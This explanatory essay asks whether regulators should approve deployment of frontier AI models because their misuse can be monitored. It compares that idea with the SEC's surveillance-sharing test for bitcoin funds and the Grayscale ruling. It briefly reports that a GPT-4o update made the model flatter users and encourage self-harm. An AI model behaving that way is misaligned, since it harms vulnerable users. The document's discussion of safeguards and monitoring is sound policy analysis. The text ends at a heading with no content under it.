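# Conditioning AI deployment approval on the regulator's ability to monitor misuse

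## What does it mean to approve an AI model because its misuse can be monitored?

A monitoring condition lets a company deploy an AI model only if someone can detect misuse of it and the regulator can learn what they detect. The model is usually a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available. Deploying it means making it available to users, through the company's own service or by publishing the model itself. Misuse is a person's deliberate use of the model to cause harm, which excludes cases where the model misbehaves without being asked to. Approval can be a licence or something looser, such as a decision to lift a restriction. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a range of options, from unrestricted deployment, through deployment with safeguards, to no deployment.

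The regulator's difficulty is clearest with a model that finds flaws in software, such as Claude Mythos Preview, which the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the same improvements made it better at both patching vulnerabilities and exploiting them. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it for a working attack in the evening and had one the next morning. Both a bank's security staff and a thief who means to rob the bank would want such a model. Refusing approval takes a tool away from a great many defenders, while granting it arms a few people who could do serious damage. Anthropic gained time by first releasing the model to a limited group of companies and open-source developers, but it expected other models of similar skill to become broadly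 available.

### Three grounds for approval

One reason to approve the model would be that it does not help attackers. Misuse resistance is the degree to which a model, with its built-in safeguards, fails to help a person who wants to do harm. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument a hypothetical developer might make, and distinguishes a model that is unable to do the harm from one that is able but is held back by safeguards. The developer of a vulnerability finder cannot argue that the model is unable, since its purpose is to find flaws. Its misuse resistance has to come from training that teaches it to refuse, and from classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that flag or block requests or answers that look harmful.

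Those safeguards hinder defenders to some extent. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that a later model's classifiers block ambiguous security requests, such as searches for vulnerabilities, and some requests that are probably benign. The post also concedes that it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompting techniques that make a model's safeguards fail.

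A regulator could instead accept that the model will sometimes help an attacker, and approve it because someone would notice and step in. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines the goal of misuse monitoring as identifying a person who is trying to reach a dangerous capability and responding so that they cannot use it to cause severe harm. Under such an approval, a model that finds software vulnerabilities might answer nearly every request from verified customers while the developer watches for any account that starts probing a hospital's network.

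The remaining ground is net benefit. The model helps attackers, nobody can reliably catch them, and the world is still better off with the model than without it. The AI company xAI left room for this in its August 2025 risk framework. As *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes it, a model with a high risk of malicious cyber use might be worth releasing to certain trusted parties if it would "empower defenders more than attackers". (xAI reissued the document in June 2026 as its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), so the sentence records the company's earlier position.)

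Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the limited release of the vulnerability finder, reported that the company and its roughly 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. But finding a flaw helps defenders only once somebody fixes it. Of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic estimated it had disclosed to open-source maintainers, 75 had been patched at that point, and some maintainers had asked the company to slow down. Part of the gap is due to timing, since the usual 90 days for a fix had not passed. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to have the advantage in the long run but allow that attackers might have it in the short run. A net-benefit argument also needs an estimate of what attackers would have done with the same model, which these figures don't provide because attackers did not have it.

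Real arguments for release combine misuse resistance with monitoring. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the same classifier rejects a harmful request (misuse resistance) and logs the incident (monitoring). One way to tell which ground an argument mainly relies on is to suppose that a safeguard fails once. The argument rests on misuse resistance if that failure leaves no other reason for release, and on monitoring if the remaining reason is that the account would show up in the logs and lose access before much happened.

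Whether an approval is based on misuse resistance or on monitoring affects what evidence should change the regulator's mind. A new jailbreak undermines an approval based on misuse resistance even if no criminal has used it. If the approval is based on monitoring, a jailbreak that the developer catches in use shows that the monitoring is working as intended. A harm that the developer's logs missed and that came to light some other way would undermine that approval.

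Safety engineers would not give these grounds equal weight. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that established standards put protection built into a product's design ahead of guards added around it, because guards can fail and people get past them. It says monitoring mainly supports "detection and escalation rather than direct risk reduction". This is a reason to prefer a model that resists misuse where a developer can build one. But when the same skill makes a model both useful and dangerous, the developer may not be able to make it resist misuse without losing too much of that skill.

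### Where the record of use comes from

Monitoring requires records of how a model is used, and whether the developer can keep them depends on how it releases the model. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has them can run the model. When a company hosts a model, the weights stay on servers that the company or its cloud provider controls. Requests and answers pass through those servers, so the host can link them to an account and keep copies. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own machine. Users don't have to send anything to the developer, so the developer has no record to search.

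A developer that lets people download its model loses more than the record of how it is used. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a host can do after release, including limiting how fast a customer can send requests, revoking access, updating safeguards, investigating abuse and discontinuing the model. According to the paper, a developer can do none of these things with a downloaded copy.

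*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, an update to the hosted model GPT-4o made it flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI could not have recalled its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had over three million downloads a month when the paper was written. The GPT-4o problem was a fault in the model rather than misuse, but the control over the servers that let OpenAI reverse the update also makes it possible to record how the model is used.

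Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models, address release decisions in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). They argue that a hosted model can have a higher risk threshold than an open-weight model with the same capabilities, because restricted access reduces some of the risk, at least where the company governs itself well. They mention partial substitutes for usage logs, such as hidden marks in a model's output or monitoring of modified copies that people host publicly, but grant that these do not fully replace logs. So the case for releasing an open-weight model has to rest on its resistance to misuse or on its net benefit.

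A developer can delay releasing a model's weights. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners first tried GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, the developer then widened access through a hosted service, and the full weights were released only after the safety evaluations were complete. A monitoring condition could have applied until the weights were released, but not afterward.

Hosting a model does not guarantee a full view of how it is used either. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024), written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, says that the host can know which companies build on its model, while the companies that build the applications know more about how people use them. If a security firm sells a code scanner that runs on another company's vulnerability-finding model, the host may see the code and the question but not know which of the firm's customers asked it.

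### Four abilities inside one word

Even for a hosted model, the word "monitoring" covers four different abilities: recording use, recognising misuse in the record, telling the regulator, and acting in time to prevent the harm.

Recording requests is technically easy. But a log that shows only that some account asked for an exploit (code that turns a flaw into an attack) does little to identify the person behind it, and a user who loses one account can open another. This is why the safety case by Clymer and colleagues includes know-your-customer checks, which verify who a customer is before or during access to a service.

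Recognising misuse is harder, and the vulnerability-finding model is close to the worst case. A maintainer and an attacker can use the same words to ask it for a security flaw in a program. They differ in whether they are responsible for the program and in what they do with the answer, and the conversation may reveal neither. A developer that uses broad criteria for misuse will routinely flag legitimate security staff. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* lists false alarms, slower responses and expense among the drawbacks of detection.

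A company can record and recognise misuse and still not report it. On 10 February 2026 an eighteen-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people, six of them at a school. OpenAI had flagged the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT about gun violence in June 2025 but had not alerted the police, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting. The province's lawsuit alleges that members of the safety team recommended calling the police and that the company's leaders overruled them. OpenAI denied similar claims in earlier lawsuits, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). Nobody can know whether a call would have prevented the attack, and the police are not an AI regulator. But the unreported flag is enough to show that a company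 can recognise a danger while the authorities remain unaware of it for months.

How quickly a developer must act on misuse depends on how fast the harm occurs. Clymer and colleagues describe a sequence for a suspicious user: a temporary suspension, then a warning, then a ban, and in egregious cases a human review and a report to the authorities. For weaknesses in the safeguards as a whole, they allow the developer a month to respond, a figure they call an arbitrary placeholder. A month would be far too long for a single exploit. Once the model has given a user working attack code, a ban prevents further requests but the user still has the exploit, and by Anthropic's count a serious software flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. To act in time, the developer would have to warn the maintainers of the affected software at once, or withhold the answer until someone has checked the request.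 Withholding the answer is already a form of misuse resistance, so for fast harms there is less difference between approving a model because its misuse can be monitored and approving it because it resists misuse.

A developer may be able to record and recognise misuse while the regulator has none of the four abilities, because it holds no logs, runs no classifier, receives no reports and cannot suspend anything. Stein and Dunlop described a similar situation in 2024. They wrote that governments were not yet empowered to obtain information about how companies integrate and use AI models, and that hosts were reluctant to disclose it for competition and privacy reasons. They contrasted this with card companies, which routinely supply anonymised payment data to the UK's statistics office. If a regulator in that position approves a model because "misuse is monitored", it is relying on the developer's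 word. To rely on more, it needs the developer to be under a duty to report, and some way to check that the reports are complete. It does not need every conversation, and Stein and Dunlop warn that government scanning of chats would limit political freedom.

### What a monitoring condition is not

Of the other tools governments use to examine AI models, pre-release testing is the closest to a monitoring condition. Testers try a model before the public has it to learn what it can do and how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. This gives the regulator evidence of how well the model resists misuse, but doesn't show what customers do with it after release. Clymer and colleagues note that safeguards can become less effective after release as the pool of adversaries grows. When Anthropic set out its commitments to the US government in June 2026, it listed early access for government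 evaluators separately from prompt notice when the company identifies significant jailbreaks or patterns of misuse.

Incident reporting looks more like monitoring, because it happens after release and the reports go to an authority. But where the law lets a company release a model unconditionally and then requires it to report serious incidents, a company that fails to report has broken a rule, and the release still stands. Under a monitoring condition, the model is released because misuse can be detected and reported, so the regulator has grounds to withdraw approval if that ability is lost. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that the US Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw approval when it lifted export controls on two Anthropic models in mid-2026 in return for promises to detect risks and report malicious activity. A monitoring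 condition also has to catch attempts at misuse, while an incident report usually follows a harm or a near miss. Ziosi and colleagues describe the value of incident reports as limiting further harm and exposing weak controls.

Liability applies later still. British Columbia's suit accuses OpenAI of negligence and of designing an unsafe product, and seeks damages, according to TechSpot's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The threat of such a suit may push a developer to monitor its users more closely, but no court requires it to prove beforehand that it can. Liability might even discourage monitoring. The province relies partly on OpenAI's own flag from June 2025, so a cautious lawyer could conclude that a company is safer if it doesn't detect misuse.

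### The comparison with bitcoin funds

The fullest legal record of a regulator reasoning about monitoring in this way comes from finance. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates securities markets, had to decide whether exchanges could list bitcoin exchange-traded products (ETPs), which are funds whose shares trade on a stock exchange and follow the price of bitcoin. The SEC feared manipulation because bitcoin trades on many platforms around the world, some of them lightly supervised, and a trader who pushed the price around there could profit at the expense of people who held the fund. So it asked, roughly, whether the listing exchange had a surveillance-sharing agreement with a market that a manipulator would probably have to trade on. Such an agreement commits two markets to give each other data on trades, clearing and customer identity. In the comparison with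 AI, the fund corresponds to the model, manipulation to misuse, and the agreement to an arrangement that passes information about requests and customers from the developer to someone who can investigate. The claim that bitcoin's market is too hard to manipulate to need surveillance corresponds to misuse resistance, and the question whether a manipulator would have to trade on the watched market corresponds to whether an attacker would have to use a watched model. The analogy has no legal force for AI, and it is inexact. Manipulation of a fund mostly hurts investors who chose to buy it, whereas an attack built with a vulnerability finder hurts people who may never have heard of the model. A manipulator also has to trade somewhere, with a counterparty, while a person who runs an open-weight model at home deals with nobody.

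## Why did the SEC require surveillance before approving bitcoin funds?

A stock exchange that wants to list a new kind of fund has to file a change to its rules, and the SEC decides whether that change is consistent with the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. Section 6(b)(5) of the Act requires an exchange, among other things, to design its rules to protect investors and the public and to "prevent fraudulent and manipulative acts and practices". The SEC developed the surveillance requirement over about thirty years by interpreting this section, which does not mention surveillance.

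The exchange carries the burden of proof. If its evidence does not let the SEC find that the rule meets the Act's requirements, the SEC must refuse. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Bats BZX Exchange, Inc.; Order Setting Aside Action* (2018), usually called the Winklevoss order, set the pattern for bitcoin. It rejected a proposal by BZX, a US stock exchange, to list a fund called the Winklevoss Bitcoin Trust. The SEC could refuse without proving that anyone was manipulating bitcoin, because BZX had to show that its rules were good enough to prevent manipulation.

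The SEC said its refusal did not rest on whether bitcoin or its underlying technology had value as an innovation or an investment, and it repeated this in later orders. It accepted that a fund might be cheaper, simpler and less risky for investors than buying bitcoin directly, but held that such benefits could not make up for a failure to meet the requirement on manipulation. Applicants therefore had to show either that someone would be able to investigate manipulation or that bitcoin's market resisted it.

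### How surveillance became a condition

Much of the early concern was about products whose prices depended on foreign markets. If a US exchange lists options on a foreign company's shares, someone can profit from the options by moving the share price on the company's home market, and the US exchange may have no access to the trading records there. In January 1994, the SEC approved options on certificates that represent foreign shares. It called surveillance-sharing agreements necessary to detect and deter manipulation, and especially important when the information was held in another country.

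In June 1994, Brandon Becker, who headed the SEC's market regulation division, wrote to the Intermarket Surveillance Group, through which exchanges share surveillance information. In the letter, the SEC's *Surveillance Sharing Agreements* (1994), Becker explained that some US exchanges had been relying on agreements meant mainly for swapping market data, which might not give an investigator routine access to anything more. To count as comprehensive, an agreement had to cover trading activity, clearing activity (the records of how trades settle and through which firms) and customer identity. The other market had to be reasonably able to obtain this information and hand it over, and no rule, law or practice, such as a secrecy law, could appear likely to prevent this. If an agreement reliably delivered only trading data, the staff classed it as a weaker "market information agreement".

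An investigator can use trading data to see which orders moved a price, but needs customer records to discover that ten accounts belong to one person.

Becker asked a foreign exchange for more than a declaration that it could share information. The exchange also had to supply copies of any laws that someone might invoke to block disclosure, and explain how likely that was. But the SEC would not insist on a comprehensive agreement for options on a foreign security if at least half of the world's trading in that security took place in US markets. The staff also considered whether a product could be "unwound", and might ask the listing exchange to promise to unwind it if the foreign market stopped providing information. Such a promise is very close to a full monitoring condition.

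In 1998 the SEC's *Amendment To Rule Filing Requirements For Self-Regulatory Organizations* let exchanges list new derivative products without a separate filing for each one. To qualify, an exchange needed a surveillance program for that class of product, as well as trading rules, procedures and listing standards that the SEC had already approved. Exchanges faced growing competition from overseas and private markets and wanted to bring products out quickly. The SEC also called for a comprehensive agreement with the markets that trade whatever the new product is based on. It said such agreements deter manipulation because they supply the information "needed to fully investigate a manipulation if it were to occur". The SEC quoted this passage twenty years later in the Winklevoss order.

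The argument for requiring a surveillance-sharing agreement is mainly about deterrence. Traders who expect an investigator to trace their manipulative trades have a reason not to make them. The agreement does not detect manipulation by itself, so someone at the exchange still has to notice a suspicious price and ask for the records. One supporter of the Winklevoss fund argued that the existing penalties already deterred manipulation enough. The SEC replied that somebody has to detect and investigate misconduct before anyone can punish it.

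BZX offered two other sources of information, the records it could demand from its registered market makers (dealers who stand ready to buy and sell the fund's shares) and bitcoin's public ledger of transactions. The SEC thought these left too much out. The records would cover only those firms. The ledger shows addresses rather than names, so an investigator could not tell from it whether one person controlled hundreds of addresses. It also does not distinguish a trade from a payment for goods.

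### The market a manipulator would have to use

An agreement with just any market would be of little use, since a manipulator could trade somewhere else. The SEC therefore asked for an agreement with a regulated "market of significant size", and defined the phrase in the Winklevoss order. A market, or a group of markets, qualifies if it meets both of these conditions:

- There is a reasonable likelihood that someone trying to manipulate the fund would also have to trade there in order to succeed.
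- Trading in the fund is unlikely to be the main influence on prices there.

The SEC called this definition illustrative and left room for other kinds of market to qualify.

Suppose a trader owns a million shares of a bitcoin fund, each worth a hundredth of a bitcoin, and bitcoin costs $8,000. The holding is worth $80 million. If the trader can raise the price by 2% for long enough to sell, they gain up to $1.6 million, minus the cost of moving the price.

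The trader could buy more of the fund's shares, but the listing exchange would see this in its own records. Buying more shares probably wouldn't work for long either, because when shares cost more than the bitcoin behind them, large dealers can swap bitcoin for newly issued shares and sell those.

A manipulator would do better to move the price of bitcoin itself on a spot market, where people buy bitcoin for immediate delivery. If the fund takes its price from a single small platform, a burst of buying there might be enough. If that platform has no agreement to share trading data with the exchange that lists the fund, the exchange's investigators cannot find out who was buying.

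A large futures market would make it harder for the trader to manipulate the spot price. Bitcoin futures are contracts to trade at an agreed price on a later date, or to pay the difference in cash. If the trader pushes up only the spot price, other people see that futures are now relatively cheap, so they buy futures and sell bitcoin until the gap closes, which brings the spot price back down. To keep the spot price up, the trader would have to push up futures as well. This is why the SEC was willing to accept a surveillance agreement with a regulated futures exchange when the spot market was unregulated. If the futures market is tiny, people cannot trade enough there to bring the spot price back down, and the manipulator can ignore the futures market.

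The condition about the fund's own influence deals with funds that are too big for the market that is supposed to help monitor them. The Winklevoss fund was to be priced from a daily auction on Gemini, a bitcoin trading platform in New York. Dealers would create its shares in blocks representing 1,000 bitcoins. In the month to 31 March 2018, the auction traded an average of 178 bitcoins per business day, so a dealer buying bitcoin for a single block could have overwhelmed it. The SEC concluded that the fund might drive prices on Gemini, whereas the agreement was meant to monitor a market that drove the fund's price.

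Earlier commodity funds won approval more easily because their futures markets were old. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Cboe BZX Exchange, Inc.; Order Disapproving a Proposed Rule Change* (2022) gives the dates. Silver futures began trading in 1933, and the SEC approved the first silver fund in 2006. The shortest gap between futures trading and a fund was for copper, whose futures began in 1988 and whose first funds came in 2012. Bitcoin futures started trading on two regulated US exchanges only in December 2017, seven months before the Winklevoss order.

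BZX objected that the SEC had never before analysed whether a futures market was "significant", and the objection had merit for some of the earlier approvals. The SEC conceded that its 2009 approvals of platinum and palladium funds did not expressly discuss surveillance agreements. It relied instead on the filings for those funds, in which the listing exchange had said it could get trading data from the world's largest precious-metals futures exchange.

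Two funds that held Hong Kong and Singapore dollars were harder for the SEC to explain. It had approved them in 2008, while noting that no futures or options on those currencies traded. The SEC answered that currency markets were deep and long established, and that banks and other regulated firms did most of the trading. This suggests that even before bitcoin, a market that was deep and well-supervised enough could make up for a missing agreement.

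### Could bitcoin's market protect itself?

The SEC agreed that an exchange would not need a surveillance agreement if it could show that bitcoin's market was inherently resistant to manipulation. BZX argued that it was, because bitcoin trades around the clock and around the world, so there is no closing price to manipulate, and anyone who wants to move the price in one place has to overpower traders everywhere else.

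The SEC denied that it required a market that nobody could manipulate, but its standard was still high. In *Self-Regulatory Organizations; NYSE Arca, Inc.; Order Disapproving a Proposed Rule Change* (2020), its order on the United States Bitcoin and Treasury Investment Trust, the SEC wrote that resistance to manipulation had to be "novel" and go beyond the protections in ordinary commodity and stock markets. It reasoned that it had required surveillance agreements for those markets too, even for options on an index of stocks that traded on exchanges it supervised. By this logic, a bitcoin market as orderly as the US stock market would still have needed surveillance. The SEC more or less said so when it wrote that, even if the applicant proved all its claims about resistance, the fund would be no more resistant than products based on traditional markets.

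#### Arbitrage

Arbitrage was the applicants' main argument. When bitcoin's price differs between platforms, traders buy on the cheaper one and sell on the more expensive one, which brings the prices back together. In the Winklevoss order, the SEC objected that BZX and its supporters had no data on how closely prices matched across the world's platforms or how quickly gaps closed. BZX did cite an estimate that gaps between four platforms trading in dollars generally closed in under a minute, but the estimate excluded Gemini and all trading in other currencies.

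The SEC also found the theory inconsistent. Arbitrageurs have to spread their money over many platforms, so a manipulator who concentrates on one of them may be able to outspend them there. This would be even easier for someone who had held a huge amount of bitcoin since its early days. One commenter estimated that fewer than 1,000 people held half of all bitcoin.

The SEC's positions on arbitrage were in some tension. Its case for watching futures presumed that arbitrage would tie spot prices to a large futures market, yet it wanted proof that arbitrage tied the spot platforms to one another. The two positions can be reconciled because surveillance can help as long as a manipulator would probably leave a trace in the futures market, whereas the applicants needed arbitrage to work so well that nobody would have to look for traces. Still, better arbitrage makes the surveillance test easier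 to satisfy and leaves less for surveillance to find.

#### Liquidity

A market with a lot of trading is harder to manipulate, and BZX said that Gemini's auction handled an average of 1,200 bitcoins a day. Using data from Gemini's website, the SEC calculated averages of 178 over one month, 122 over three months and 138 over six, and the medians were even lower. Supporters of the fund also said that private trading away from the platforms would absorb shocks, but they had no data to support this.

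BZX pointed to the auction's record of accurate prices. From its launch until May 2017, the auction price had differed from the median price on US platforms by an average of 0.52%. The SEC replied, in what seems to me the strongest part of its case, that those figures came from a time when no fund depended on the auction. A fund would give people a new reason to manipulate the auction, so its past accuracy was weak evidence that its prices would stay accurate.

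#### A price index

Later applicants spread the risk over several platforms. The 2020 fund would have valued its bitcoin with the CME CF Bitcoin Reference Rate, an index based on trades at five spot platforms. The index's administrator compared pairs of these platforms minute by minute over twelve months, during the daily window in which it collects prices, and found average correlations between 85% and 91%. In a separate check, leaving out one platform changed the rate by an average of 0.008% at most, although the largest single difference was just over 1%.

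This is decent evidence that one rogue platform could not easily distort the index, and the SEC accepted that the index would reduce the risk. But the five platforms are part of a much larger market. If somebody pushes up the price on a big platform outside the index, arbitrage can spread the false price to all five, and their prices will still match. The SEC noted that the applicant had not addressed whether prices on the five platforms led or followed prices elsewhere.

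### Evidence of fake trading and manipulation

In October 2019, the SEC refused to approve a bitcoin fund from Bitwise, an asset manager. According to the SEC, Bitwise had presented an analysis asserting that fake and non-economic activity made up 95% of the bitcoin spot market. This included wash trades, in which the same person is in effect both buyer and seller. Bitwise wanted to show that the remaining platforms were the real market and that prices there resisted manipulation. The SEC replied that Bitwise and the listing exchange had not shown that prices in the real market were unaffected by the fake activity.

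A platform can invent trades at the going rate to look busy, so fake volume does not necessarily mean a false price. But it makes any market's share of total trading hard to measure. The SEC had already run into this problem in the Winklevoss order, when it tried to judge the size of the futures markets and found no reliable figures for spot trading.

The evidence about prices came from academic papers that the SEC cited in the same order. John Griffin and Amin Shams studied Tether, a cryptocurrency whose issuer claims to back it with US dollars. They used the public ledgers of Tether and bitcoin to test whether new Tether met investor demand or propped up bitcoin's price. They found that entities connected with one trading platform bought bitcoin with Tether when prices were falling, and that prices then rose. These entities bought more aggressively just below round-number prices. The periods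 with the strongest flows of Tether into bitcoin were associated with half of bitcoin's compounded return between March 2017 and March 2018.

An association like this cannot establish intent. A paper by W.C. Wei also found no evidence that issuing Tether raised bitcoin's later returns. The SEC gave Wei's result less weight, partly because it used daily prices. Griffin and Shams had found the largest effects three to twelve hours after new Tether appeared, and daily prices could easily obscure them.

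Neil Gandal and colleagues studied fraudulent trading on a single platform in 2013. The dollar price of bitcoin rose four to five percent on average on days when the fraud occurred, and fell slightly on other days. The fraudsters may have been more active when the price was already climbing, but the gap is large.

Regulated platforms had problems too. BZX's proposal described a 2014 bitcoin swap on TeraExchange as the first on a platform regulated by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US futures regulator. The commission later found that TeraExchange had arranged the swap as a wash trade and then issued a press release to make it look like real activity.

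The SEC said it would have reached the same conclusion about manipulation resistance without the academic studies. This is believable because, although the studies made BZX's claim less plausible, BZX had the burden of proof and had not supported the claim well enough.

### The refusals from 2018 to 2023

The Winklevoss proposal included a surveillance-sharing agreement between BZX and Gemini, but the SEC did not consider Gemini an adequate partner. New York's financial regulator supervised Gemini's capital, cybersecurity and anti-money-laundering controls, but the SEC had no evidence that anyone reviewed Gemini's trading rules and operations, as happens at a national stock exchange. There was also no evidence that a manipulator would have to trade on Gemini.

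The new futures markets did not persuade the SEC to approve the proposal. The median daily volume up to late April 2018 was 9,180 bitcoins at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) and 5,440 at the Cboe Futures Exchange. In March, the president of Cboe Global Markets had told SEC staff that futures volumes might not be enough to support bitcoin funds. The commissioners voted 3–1 to reject the proposal, according to the law firm Hunton. Hester Peirce dissented, arguing that the majority had wrongly focused on the spot market (Mondaq, 2018).

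In August 2018 the SEC rejected two GraniteShares funds, finding that the exchange had offered no evidence that bitcoin futures markets were of significant size.

By 2020 applicants were relying more heavily on the CME. NYSE Arca, the exchange behind that year's proposal, did not challenge the SEC's standard and argued that the CME's futures market met it. The SEC concluded that NYSE Arca had not shown that a manipulator would be reasonably likely to trade in that market.

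Much of this disagreement depends on whether futures prices lead spot prices. If price movements usually appear in futures first, someone who wants to manipulate bitcoin's price has good reason to trade futures, and the CME will have records of those trades. If spot prices lead, the manipulator can buy on an unregulated platform and futures prices will follow, so the CME's records would contain other traders' reactions rather than the manipulator's trades.

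Even good data on whether futures or spot prices move first would be only indirect evidence for the SEC's test, which concerns how a manipulator would behave. Futures might lead on ordinary days because professional traders respond to news there, while someone with a large stock of coins could still find a thinly traded spot platform the cheapest place to push the price. Or futures might usually lag, but a manipulator might still have to trade them to stop arbitrage from undoing the scheme.

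In October 2022 the SEC refused the WisdomTree Bitcoin Trust under the same framework, less than a year after refusing a nearly identical proposal. It listed seventeen earlier refusals of bitcoin funds and two approvals, both for funds based on bitcoin futures. The SEC refused another BZX proposal in March 2023, in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Cboe BZX Exchange, Inc.; Order Disapproving a Proposed Rule Change* (2023). Lexis Legal News' *D.C. Circuit Vacates SEC Order Blocking Bitcoin ETP From Exchange* reports that a federal appeals court vacated one of the denials. The SEC then approved the first spot bitcoin funds in 2024.

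## Did the SEC's reasoning survive the courts and the market?

The SEC's basic idea survived, but the strict test it had used to refuse spot bitcoin funds held up less well. A federal court found that the SEC had applied the test unequally. The SEC then approved the funds, still relying on the listing exchange's access to surveillance data from a related market, but maintained that they failed the test. In 2025 it let exchanges list many such funds without meeting the test. The first objections had come from inside the SEC, five years before the court ruled.

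### Peirce's dissent

Commissioner Hester Peirce thought her colleagues should have judged the Winklevoss fund by the exchange's rules, not by the market underlying the fund. The statute requires "the rules of the exchange" to be designed to prevent manipulation and, as Peirce (2018) pointed out in *Dissent of Commissioner Hester M. Peirce to Release No. 34-83723*, does not mention underlying markets. She thought BZX's rules met this requirement because they set listing standards, limited what market makers could do, gave the exchange access to some of their records and let it halt trading. She added that an exchange has legal duties and business reasons to prevent manipulation of its own products.

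Peirce also accused the majority of merit regulation, which means deciding whether an investment is good enough for the public instead of ensuring that investors have the information to decide for themselves. The majority had worried about past manipulation, unregulated platforms and people who held huge amounts of bitcoin. Peirce saw these as worries about bitcoin as an investment. She cited a lawyer's letter that imagined the SEC treating company shares in the same way. Before a company could list, the SEC would assess the misconduct common in its industry and might demand an information-sharing agreement with whoever polices that industry, which would plainly be a judgement on the industry.

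She thought the refusal might even prolong the problems that prompted it. A listed fund would bring in large institutions. Their trading would pull prices on different platforms closer together, and their demands would push the platforms to improve security. Without a fund, small investors who wanted bitcoin would buy it directly, with fewer disclosures.

In the Winklevoss order, the majority answered that BZX had failed to prove its case, whatever bitcoin was worth. The SEC also left open the possibility of approving such a product later, saying that regulated bitcoin markets might grow until an exchange could rely on them. In a later court case, its lawyers gave a better answer to the point about the exchange's rules, citing the SEC's long practice of asking about surveillance when a product and the assets behind it trade in different markets. The comparison with company shares is weaker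 than it looks, since those shares get their price mainly from trading on exchanges that the SEC supervises.

The charge of merit regulation is harder to dismiss. Peirce warned that applying the same standard to all commodity funds would endanger many existing ones, because rumours of manipulation are common in commodity markets. A standard that only one kind of product has to meet can amount to a judgement on that product, even if the regulator doesn't intend one. The SEC eventually lost in court over a narrower version of this complaint.

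### The Grayscale ruling

In April and May 2022, the SEC approved two funds, from Teucrium and Valkyrie, that held bitcoin futures traded on the CME. In June it refused to let NYSE Arca list the Grayscale Bitcoin Trust, which held bitcoin itself. Grayscale owned 3.4% of all the bitcoin in existence. Its shares traded off the exchanges for as much as 30% less than the value of the bitcoin behind them, and Grayscale estimated that a listing would recover more than $4 billion for its investors. Grayscale challenged the refusal in the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia.

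A court reviewing such a refusal asks whether the agency's decision was reasonable and reasonably explained, not whether the court would have made the same choice. An agency that treats similar cases differently has to give a good reason. In *Grayscale Investments, LLC v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, Rao (2023) therefore considered first whether the products were similar in the ways that mattered to the SEC's test, and then whether the SEC had justified treating them differently.

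The court found two relevant similarities:

- **Prices.** Grayscale had presented evidence of a 99.9% correlation between the spot price of bitcoin and the price of CME futures, which the SEC did not contest. This was no accident, because the futures settle against an index of spot prices. Four of the six platforms in that index also supplied prices for the index that Grayscale used.
- **Surveillance.** The exchanges listing the futures funds had the same surveillance-sharing agreement with the CME as the exchange that wanted to list Grayscale.

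When the SEC approved the futures funds, it also found that the CME's surveillance could capture the effects of an attempt to manipulate those funds, even if the manipulator traded somewhere else. The court saw no reason why the same surveillance would not capture the effects of an attempt to manipulate a spot fund.

#### The SEC's defence

*Final Brief for Respondent Securities and Exchange Commission*, by SEC lawyers Barbero, Conley and colleagues, replied that Grayscale was arguing about how likely fraud was, while the SEC had asked whether fraud would go undetected. The futures in the approved funds trade only on the CME, so anyone manipulating one of those funds will probably have to move a price that the CME watches. But bitcoin itself trades on platforms that no federal market regulator oversees, and the SEC had never found that the CME could detect all manipulation there.

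The distinction makes sense in principle. Suppose a trader pushes up the spot price for three minutes and futures barely move. People who own a futures fund lose nothing, even if the CME notices nothing. But people who buy a spot fund during those minutes may overpay, and the CME's records will be of little help. The brief said that a daily correlation could not show how often this could happen, and that Grayscale had supplied no data on how futures reacted to actual episodes of spot manipulation.

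The court was unpersuaded because the SEC had given no reason to think that the link between the two prices would break. The court agreed that correlation does not prove causation, but it reasoned that because a futures contract gets its value from bitcoin, a nearly perfect correlation was "at least strong evidence of causation". The SEC had also demanded more from Grayscale than from the futures funds. It called evidence on whether futures prices lead spot prices "unnecessary" for the futures funds and "central" for Grayscale, and it excused the futures funds from showing that a manipulator would have to trade on the CME.

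The other half of the SEC's test was whether trading in the fund would become the main influence on CME prices. The SEC had compared Grayscale's assets of about $30 billion with $1.7 billion of open futures contracts on the CME. But Grayscale owned no futures, so trading in its shares could affect futures only through the spot price, and the SEC did not suggest that Grayscale could dominate the spot price. Over two years, Grayscale had taken in nearly $7 billion while the total value of bitcoin grew by $721 billion.

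The SEC had relied on the growth of the CME's market when it approved the futures funds. Trading there rose from $737 million in December 2017 to $44.6 billion in December 2021. The court thought this reasoning applied equally to Grayscale. In its brief, the SEC said that the futures funds at least had a track record, since three earlier ones had gathered $1.39 billion without visible disruption. That was true, but spot funds could not build a track record on US exchanges until the SEC approved a spot fund.

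#### What the court left open

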